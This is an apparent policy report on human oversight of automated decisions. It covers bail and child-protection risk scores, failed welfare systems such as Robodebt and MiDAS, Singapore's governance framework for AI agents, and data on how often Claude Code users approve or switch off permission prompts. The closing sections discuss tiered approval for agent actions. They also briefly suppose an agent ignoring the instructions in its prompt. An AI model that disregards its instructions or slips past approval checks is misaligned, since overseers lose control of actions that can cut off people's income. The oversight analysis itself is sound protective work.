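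This result conflicts with Green and Chen's experiments, in which people would have done better by copying a risk score. One likely reason is that the judge had an affidavit and could hear from lawyers, while the participants had almost nothing beyond the score's inputs. The comparison also depends on the county's threshold for recommending cash bail. A useful score with a harsh threshold can produce worse decisions than a judge, and a different threshold might have narrowed the gap. The analysis covers one judge and about 40% of the trial's cases, so it can't show that judges in general are better than scores.

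*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. The trial randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed defendants for two years. Scores moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a high score of 5 for new crime, for example, 45% went free without cash bail when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But there was no statistically significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or the share of all defendants who committed a new crime, which was 28% when scores were available and 27% when they were not.

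Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to deter few people. They estimate that cash bail would prevent misconduct by only about 5% of defendants. If that share applied to defendants who scored 5, imposing bail on another 13 in every 100 would prevent misconduct by fewer than one. A better score or a more careful judge could therefore have achieved little through the bail decision. At the benefits agency, by contrast, reversing a wrongful decision to stop payments directly prevents a loss of income.

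*Triage Score* criticizes risk scores on the same grounds. A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but an official needs to know how much intervening would change. Cash bail would prevent some defendants from offending, cause others to offend, and make no difference to the rest, who would either offend or stay out of trouble regardless. Two defendants with the same risk score can therefore need different decisions. In Utah, where the score made judges more lenient, the case for showing it to them generally grew stronger as the researchers gave more weight to the drawbacks of cash bail. The trial could not settle how much weight those drawbacks should get.

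*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the main evidence about individual judges. It covers bail decisions in one US city, using data that begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that it used variation that already existed in the courts rather than an experiment. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. These judges resemble Office D.

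The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges used more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less strongly to highly salient events. This fits a distinction that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make in their 2026 review. Judges see some informative facts that an algorithm does not, such as signs of remorse, but they also get tired and see noise, such as a defendant's demeanour. Whether an override helps or harms depends on whether it reflects the facts or the noise.

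The Dane County and city results are compatible, since the Dane County judge may have been unusually good or the local recommendations unusually poor. For an agency, the variation between people may matter more than the average. A rule that "a caseworker approves each stop" does not distinguish between caseworkers, but the city's data suggest that two people in the same job can have opposite effects on the error rate.

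Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that evidence on when overriding them helps is limited. They also report published results for how well six pretrial instruments rank defendants by risk, which range from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Judges have more to correct in these scores than they would in the output of an accurate modern system, so high override rates in courts are weak evidence about how officials would treat current AI.

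### Screeners who noticed wrong scores

Child protection provides a more encouraging example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible abuse or neglect see a score predicting a child's risk. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the score's inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some children. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval.

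This finding is closer than the bail studies to what the benefits agency wants from its caseworkers, because the fault created errors that researchers could identify afterwards. It also conflicts with experiments in which people could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. Unlike most participants in those experiments, the screeners had information from the caller to compare with the score. But the study was observational and covered only one kind of fault. It shows that screeners resisted wrong scores more than correct ones, but they may still have followed many wrong scores.

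### The child protection experiment

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a Colorado county involving 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. They had only minutes to consider each report, and they chose to investigate about 30%. Missing a dangerous case could leave a child with an abuser, while an unnecessary investigation could be intrusive and traumatic for a family.

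The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The researchers randomised by household, and a family kept its original assignment if someone reported it again. For families in the treatment group, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted the probability that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. For the control group, the same screen showed no score. Teams looked up the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

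The score used records of the family's past contact with child protection and social services, most of which workers could already look up. It did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged workers to consult the score but trained them not to rely on it alone. For example, state law required an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if a child with no history had a low score. Workers were also not supposed to investigate if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect under state law, even if a child's long history produced a high score.

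Grimon and Mills measured harm with state-wide hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the algorithm's developers had used. They combined six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index:

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of access to the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
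| Share of children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60% lower) | 0.004 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The value for the harm index is only just below that. The researchers chose the index's six components in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. All six components showed less harm, but none of the differences was significant on its own at the 5% level. The trial also detected no change in new reports to child protection or in foster care placements, although it was too small to support much of a conclusion about placements. The evidence of less harm is good, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

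For 11% of the children in the treatment group, workers tried to see the score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the control group, which supports the conclusion that seeing the score had a real effect.

Workers with access to the score did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often, than workers without it. In both groups, a child's chance of an investigation hardly depended on the score. If it had not depended on the score at all, about 42% of decisions would have differed from a rule of investigating the highest-scoring 30% of children. Children did better when workers had the tool, even though an auditor might take such a high rate of disagreement as a sign that it was useless.

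Workers seem to have achieved the improvement by choosing different children to investigate at every level of the score. Among families that workers investigated, the share in which they found an injured child rose from 6% to about 11%. Children whom workers did not investigate later suffered somewhat less harm than uninvestigated children in the control group. This suggests that workers were missing fewer dangerous cases, although the result was only marginally significant. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old more often. Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised the family's history and left workers free to concentrate on what had changed. The gains were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

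Requiring workers to investigate every child with the top score might have added little. Among top-scoring children whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average in the control group, but only 0.1 above it when workers had the score. Workers with the score had already found many of the children whom the requirement would have caught.

Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone if it had sent investigators to the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom workers had investigated but the algorithm would have skipped would have been no worse off. Workers with the score still did slightly better than this best case under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that a score can improve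 human decisions than that people with a score do better than the algorithm alone.

These results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI combine well when the people are already better at the task than the AI. The county gave its workers an advantage by keeping the new allegation out of the algorithm, so every team knew something important that the score did not reflect. The workers also decided in groups. By contrast, most laboratory participants, and probably many benefits caseworkers, review a finished recommendation alone, using the same facts as the system.

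### Who gains and who loses

Averages can hide effects on particular groups. In the Colorado control group, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When workers could see the score, the two rates were comparable. The size of this effect is uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups the researchers compared.

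The evidence on children's health is weaker. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income were 50–80% smaller when workers had the score, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command. They estimate that letting an algorithm decide alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated, without a matching reduction in harm. In this county, it appears that the score corrected one bias in workers' decisions and that workers prevented others the score would have introduced.

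In Dane County, early data suggested that risk scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. For example, cash bail for non-white women fell from 17 of 81 cases to 6 of 73. If the pattern was real, the scores widened an existing gap between the sexes. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences, and the final report found no change in measures of racial fairness.

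Following the recommendations automatically would probably have been worse for non-white defendants. The excess of unnecessary cash bail was particularly large for them, so the judge's freedom to be more lenient protected them most. But discretion disadvantaged black defendants in Green and Chen's first experiment, where participants raised predictions above the score more often for them than for white defendants.

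### Welfare offices

The evidence is thinnest for decisions like those of the benefits agency. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Either Office A or Office B could have an override rate that low. The EDPS reports that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes, which makes Office B more plausible, but we can't tell from the rate alone how many people got the wrong profile.

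*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess eligibility for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written from the law, rather than learning from data. In its public register of algorithms, the city labels Avola high-risk and emphasises that a caseworker makes the final decision.

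The researchers held interviews and workshops with four municipal staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Participants mapped who controls the system and who receives information about its failures, and the researchers used these maps to work out how a wrong decision could get through. In one scenario, a government record is out of date, Avola wrongly finds the applicant ineligible, and the caseworker trusts the result because the tool "implements the law". The decision has to pass through the caseworker, but this check fails because the result looks like a legal fact rather than a prediction that might be wrong.

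A civil society participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might have too little time to disagree, and might have to justify each disagreement in writing to quality-assurance staff. If so, correcting a wrong refusal would take more work than approving it, and people in *Bias in the Loop* corrected fewer errors when correcting them took more work. But none of the eight participants was a caseworker, so these pressures are informed guesses.

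The documents provide firmer evidence of another problem: nobody tracked the tool's error metrics. De Troya and colleagues found this in the city's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Staff may also handle complaints one by one without looking for patterns, which could make a fault affecting many applicants look like a series of unrelated mistakes.

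## Official inquiries and audits of government systems that failed

If an agency doesn't track its system's errors, the errors may stay hidden until an inquiry or audit reopens the files. That happened with Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering benefits, and with MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Both systems decided many cases without human review, and a caseworker who was free to look for better evidence could have prevented much of the harm. But both also estimated income in the same faulty way, and staff who followed that method made the same mistakes.

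Human involvement also failed in the Netherlands, where the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and the highest administrative court backed the tax office. Amsterdam later tested a more careful system, Smart Check, and dropped it after measuring its results.

### Averaging people's income

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. A person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but tax records showed what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The system looked for discrepancies between the two, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If the recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

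Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. If the employer's figure covered the whole year, averaging would give A$1,000 for every fortnight. The system would record A$1,000 of income for each fortnight on benefits, when the person had reported none, and the government would demand money back from someone who had reported everything correctly. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits don't have it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the method, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

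Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar assumption between 2013 and 2015. It spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly across its weeks to show that they had worked while claiming unemployment benefit, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method.

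Smaller mismatches could also lead to an accusation. Northern Express (2025) describes a part-time worker who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each paycheck for each week. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures differed, and MiDAS concluded without human review that she had committed fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

### Removing the compliance officers

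Australian officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but used discrepancies only to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review. Before anyone owed anything, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific pay records.

Under Robodebt, the income total reported by a recipient's employer was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

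Humans within the department were out of the loop. A debt went ahead unless someone successfully objected, which looks a little like having a human over the loop, but the person who had to object was the recipient, not a supervisor. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* describes the department as having largely outsourced the checking to recipients. They needed pay records from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some had moved house and never saw the letter. Others correctly confirmed the employer's total without knowing that the system would average it.

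By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. *Accountability and justice*, which called for a royal commission, estimates that the scheme eventually raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government agreed to repay A$746 million to some 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and to write off A$1.751 billion in debts. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion.

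### What a matrix would have required

The table places the four systems on a severity-likelihood matrix, using what investigators later found out:

| System | Human role in practice | Probable position |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, online phase | Out of the loop | High severity, high likelihood |
| MiDAS | Out of the loop for about two-thirds of the fraud findings that the state later reviewed, with an investigator involved in the rest | High severity, high likelihood |
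| Dutch childcare benefits | A model scored applications for risk, and officials reviewed files | High severity, high likelihood |
| Smart Check | The model chose whom to investigate, and officials made every decision about benefits | Moderate severity, high likelihood |

ASEAN's guide would generally have recommended a human in the loop for the first three. Hong Kong's framework would also have rated them high-risk, but its exception for cost could have allowed Robodebt to run without a human in the loop. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, reviewing the 866,857 discrepancies in the original plan would have taken 43 years. The department could have called this impracticable and chosen supervision instead. It would have been better to conclude that it had no safe way to collect debts on that scale.

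Before the launch, the department also had evidence of how likely harm was. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so it could have predicted that the system would average the incomes of most of the rest.

But the likelihood estimate would have come from the officials promoting the scheme. Their proposal to Cabinet falsely stated that the way they assessed income would not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent complaints body, later accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. An assessor who trusted these assurances could have rated errors as unlikely, moving Robodebt to the cell for severe but rare harm, where ASEAN's guide doesn't clearly require human approval. The EU's list would have been harder to get around, because a low error rate doesn't remove a benefit system from it.

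### Whether a reviewer would have helped

The old compliance officers would probably have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts, because they asked for records of what people had earned. But in 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff still relied on the employer's total when a recipient did not respond. These debts could be just as wrong as the automated ones. The old process protected people because officers had to look for better evidence, and human approval without that duty would have added little protection.

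Michigan is the only one of these cases with figures for both kinds of decision. The state reviewed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
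|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports the more widely quoted error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage that covered only some of the cases. The agency said that in most reversed cases, claimants had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The table therefore measures false accusations of fraud more than wrongly stopped benefits.

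The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but it can't show how much. The agency did not refer cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The review also covered only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so the table leaves out the errors that investigators caught when they cleared someone.

Two extreme assumptions show how much this matters:

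- **The referred accusations were as unreliable as the others.** If 85% were wrong and investigators upheld every correct one, they must have cleared 86% of the wrong ones to bring the error rate down to 44%.
- **The referred accusations were more reliable.** If only 44% were wrong to begin with, the investigators need not have cleared anyone.

The same figures are therefore consistent with detection rates of both 86% and zero. Excluding 4,955 appealed cases adds to the uncertainty, since claimants in one group may have been more likely to appeal. The agency also reversed findings that rested on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often difficult to get, so some people who had committed fraud may have had their findings reversed.

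Even so, about 9,900 findings that were later reversed on review had come from a process that included an investigator. About halfway through reviewing these cases, the agency published its reasons for the reversals. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. Another 15% came from new information the agency obtained after reaching the claimant, and 7.5% from information that had arrived after the original decision.

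Investigators had mostly been applying the agency's own rule. If the agency had never used averaging, about 20% of the remaining findings would still have needed reversing. Phoning the claimant earlier might have prevented some of these errors, but others may have been harder to spot. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a fault in importing data meant that MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed. An investigator who checked only the same records would have lacked the same information.

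Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and now requires staff to review every accusation. But Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that a lawyer for claimants was still getting daily calls about similar problems. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in cases that went through appeals. Those cases covered more than fraud. The agency's overall error rate was probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

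### Rules, policies and appeals

A caseworker can usually reject a wrong decision but not the rule behind it. Several members of the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals did what very good reviewers would do and cancelled debts, because income averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

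Legal warnings did not stop the averaging either. In-house lawyers at the department responsible for benefits policy warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and an outside firm advised in a 2018 draft that it was not permissible. Nobody finalised or acted on the draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court. A compliance officer with doubts about the rule would have had much less influence than the tribunal or the lawyers.

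Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many could not appeal in time. A right to human review does little to help people who don't know there is a decision to challenge.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the reviewers were part of the problem. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes the tax office's risk classification model, which scored benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Agencies often use such scores to select cases for officials to review. The privacy regulator found that the tax office had also processed applicants' second nationality, which was irrelevant to their entitlement. The tax office should have deleted this information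 in 2014 but still held it for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

The staff were not a neutral check on the model. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes an audit that found the tax authorities had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". Application forms don't normally record appearance, so at least some of this focus probably came from officials' own judgement. Being on the tax authority's blacklist also raised a family's risk score. An official's suspicion could therefore increase the score, and the next official could treat the score as independent evidence.

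Nearly 35,000 parents faced false accusations over six years in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some went to court and lost. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the Raad van State, the highest administrative court, upheld the tax office's position. Parliament's inquiry found institutional bias and officials who had hidden information, and another approval step in the same office would have done little about either problem.

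The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended measures that could catch errors in the rules automated systems apply. It wanted agencies to publish their business rules so that independent experts could examine them, and the government to consider giving an official body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing significant first-level tribunal decisions on benefits and giving frontline staff a better way to report problems, so that staff who saw the same mistake in many files could report the pattern as well as correct each file.

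### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, with the Dutch scandals in mind. The city's caseworkers screen applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people and be right more often. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

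Amsterdam's human safeguards were stronger than those in the other three systems. After the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the municipality's entry in the public register of algorithms. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias.

An early test nevertheless found bias against people without Dutch citizenship. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

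| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Across all applicants, non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, which was the measure the city had chosen. An employee who saw only flagged applications would have missed this pattern. They would have found more mistakes among the Dutch applications and could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

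The city adjusted the training data, and the gap almost disappeared in tests. It then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot.

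Someone with overall authority (human-in-command) made this decision, based on results across many applicants. The three employees could have kept a wrongly flagged applicant from losing benefits, but the applicant might still have had to hand over bank statements or wait longer for a payment.

Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, whose flags had been biased against women and Dutch nationals in the city's earlier test. It is unclear whether they would have done better than the model on the pilot's applications. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced their screening, which made a comparison impossible, but the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application in parallel.

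### Cases that never reach an inquiry

Inquiries usually follow scandals, so they can't show how often each level of oversight fails. Suppose 20 of 100 benefit systems without human review fail badly, and so do 20 of 400 systems in which a caseworker approves each decision. Inquiries would investigate 20 failures of each kind. A reader of the reports might think that approval made no difference, although the systems without it failed four times as often.

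The best reviewers leave especially little evidence because a public inquiry is unnecessary when a caseworker notices a faulty rule in its first week and a manager fixes it. Wrongful refusals may also go unnoticed if applicants assume that the agency was right. Michigan's review was better than most at finding such errors because it reopened cases whether or not anyone had complained, but it still left out the people investigators had cleared. Smart Check is well documented mainly because Amsterdam agreed to release its code and run tests for journalists.

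Hindsight also makes the risk ratings look easier than they were. The failures of income averaging are obvious after 990 pages of findings, but an official with a one-page project description would have had less information. That is a weak excuse for Robodebt, though, because the department had its own pilot results and legal advice in 2015.

### Who took the blame

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a blamed operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The Uber crash fits this pattern well, because the operator was held responsible and the company was not. If benefit systems followed the same pattern, inquiries would mostly have blamed caseworkers.

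The main consequences fell on more senior people and on institutions. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which heard evidence from more than 40 witnesses. The NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not, according to its *Monthly update March 2026* (2026). Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) identifies the two as Mark Withnell, a general manager who misled another department while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary who misled the Ombudsman. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

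The four it cleared included former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal as social services minister. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Some responsibility therefore moved down from a minister to public servants, but only to those well above the staff who dealt with recipients.

The Dutch government resigned in 2021, although Mark Rutte's coalition regrouped 225 days later. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Michigan appointed new managers and began refunding more than $20.8 million. One of the new managers, Michelle Beebe, said her focus was to fix problems, "not to place blame or take credit".

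These cases are only a weak test of Elish's idea. Robodebt and the automatic part of MiDAS had no caseworker close enough to each decision to be blamed for it. A royal commission can also follow the documents up to ministers, whereas an internal investigation of one mistake may stop at the caseworker who signed the letter.

Before the inquiries, claimants took most of the blame. Applying Elish's term to them stretches it, because they were not operators, but they were the people nearest to the decision and the agencies treated the discrepancies as their fault. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, agreed to a repayment plan in 2017, but the benefits agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, and she could not afford medical care for her daughter.

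## Studies of people supervising AI agents

The agencies in these inquiries used software that produced one kind of result, such as a debt or a fraud finding. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out in several steps using tools such as databases, email and payment systems. A single task can include both looking up a record, which does little harm, and cutting off someone's income, which may do serious harm.

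A single risk rating doesn't suit such a system. If the benefits agency rated its agent by its most dangerous action, caseworkers would have to approve every file it opened. If the agency rated it by a typical action, the agent would stop payments without any human involvement. Each action therefore needs its own oversight tier, in addition to the tier for the system as a whole.

Errors also build up over a long task. If an agent takes 20 steps with an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each, it has an 18% chance of making at least one. Later steps may then follow correctly from the mistake. For example, an agent that misreads the date on a payslip can still write a clear letter and propose a stop that would be right if the date were correct. A caseworker who sees only the last step has little reason to object.

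### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026). Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It still defines risk by likelihood and severity, which it calls impact, but it lists factors that affect each one instead of using the 2020 grid:

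| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions | Impact |
| Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data | Impact |
| Scope of actions | Reads a database | Changes it | Impact |
| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation | Impact |
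| External systems | Uses trusted internal sources | Uses the open web | Both |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses its own steps | Likelihood |
| Task complexity | Lists action points from a meeting | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy | Likelihood |
| Outside provider | In-house, fully visible | Supplier discloses little | Likelihood |
| System complexity | One agent working in sequence | Several agents handing work to each other | Likelihood |

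Reversibility was in a footnote in 2020 and is now one of the main factors. The likelihood factors are also easier to use than an error rate, which nobody knows for a new agent. But IMDA doesn't weight the factors or combine them into a score, so two offices could still rate the same agent differently.

IMDA recommends that an organisation limit what an agent can do before deciding where people should approve its actions. The organisation should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a written procedure, and have a way to take it offline. This is anticipatory supervision in Baum and Laux's sense. IMDA prefers that the surrounding software enforce the limits, because the agent may ignore instructions in its prompt. For example, an agent with no password for the payment system can't stop a payment, even if it concludes that it should.

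People should then approve four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything else that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

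The January edition had the same list. Version 1.5 adds that organisations should monitor how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides and fast responses may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping. The example of the four invented benefits offices showed that an override rate alone can't establish whether they are.

IMDA also suggests refusing an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. An action that needs approval then stays blocked even if the approval request times out.

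Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work, gives IMDA a working example. It scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the person asking confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
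| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The top tier is stricter than a human in the loop, because people do the work themselves. None of the published matrices has such a tier, although it prevents reviewers from deferring to the system's proposal. The lowest tier may be too relaxed. Dayos calls the requests in this tier fully reversible, but withdrawing someone's access doesn't undo what they have already read. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates.

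### One task in the benefits office

Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent that reads a claimant's file, drafts a letter, changes the record and stops the payment. Applying IMDA's approach might give these tiers:

| Action | What could go wrong | Can staff undo it? | Oversight | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | It opens the wrong person's file | Not the loss of privacy | No approval | Access only to the assigned case |
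| Draft a letter | It gives a wrong reason or unnecessary personal details | Yes, until someone sends it | No approval for the draft, approval before sending | No access to email or post |
| Change the record | It enters an out-of-date income | Yes, if the old entry survives and nothing has acted on the new one | Supervisor for contact details, approval for anything that affects entitlement | No power to delete entries |
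| Stop the payment | An entitled person loses their income | The money, but perhaps not the home | A caseworker approves | A maximum number of stops a day |

The record change is the easiest to underrate because correcting a number in a database looks minor. If the payment system reads that number every night, changing it could stop the payment even if the agent never takes the fourth step. The agency should therefore rate an action by all its effects.

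By the time the agent asks the caseworker to approve a step, it may already have changed the record that the caseworker would use to check that step. The approval screen therefore needs to show the original payslip and the old entry.

Approving fewer actions leaves more time for each. If the agent carries out 800 actions a day, including 10 payment stops, 400 minutes of staff time allows 30 seconds for every action or 40 minutes for every payment stop, which is long enough for a caseworker to phone the claimant.

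### How often people approve, interrupt and switch off prompts

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which makes a coding agent called Claude Code. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

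These users were moving from approving each action to supervising. Anthropic cautions, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the change may just be people adjusting the default settings to their taste. More interruptions don't prove better oversight, since the figures don't show whether users stopped the right actions. The longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, but the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds.

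Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). They rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Most individual commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate may be close to correct. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with one readable plan than with each command in a long series.

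In mid-2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Each of these choices takes a person out of the loop for later commands, usually without anyone reconsidering the risk.

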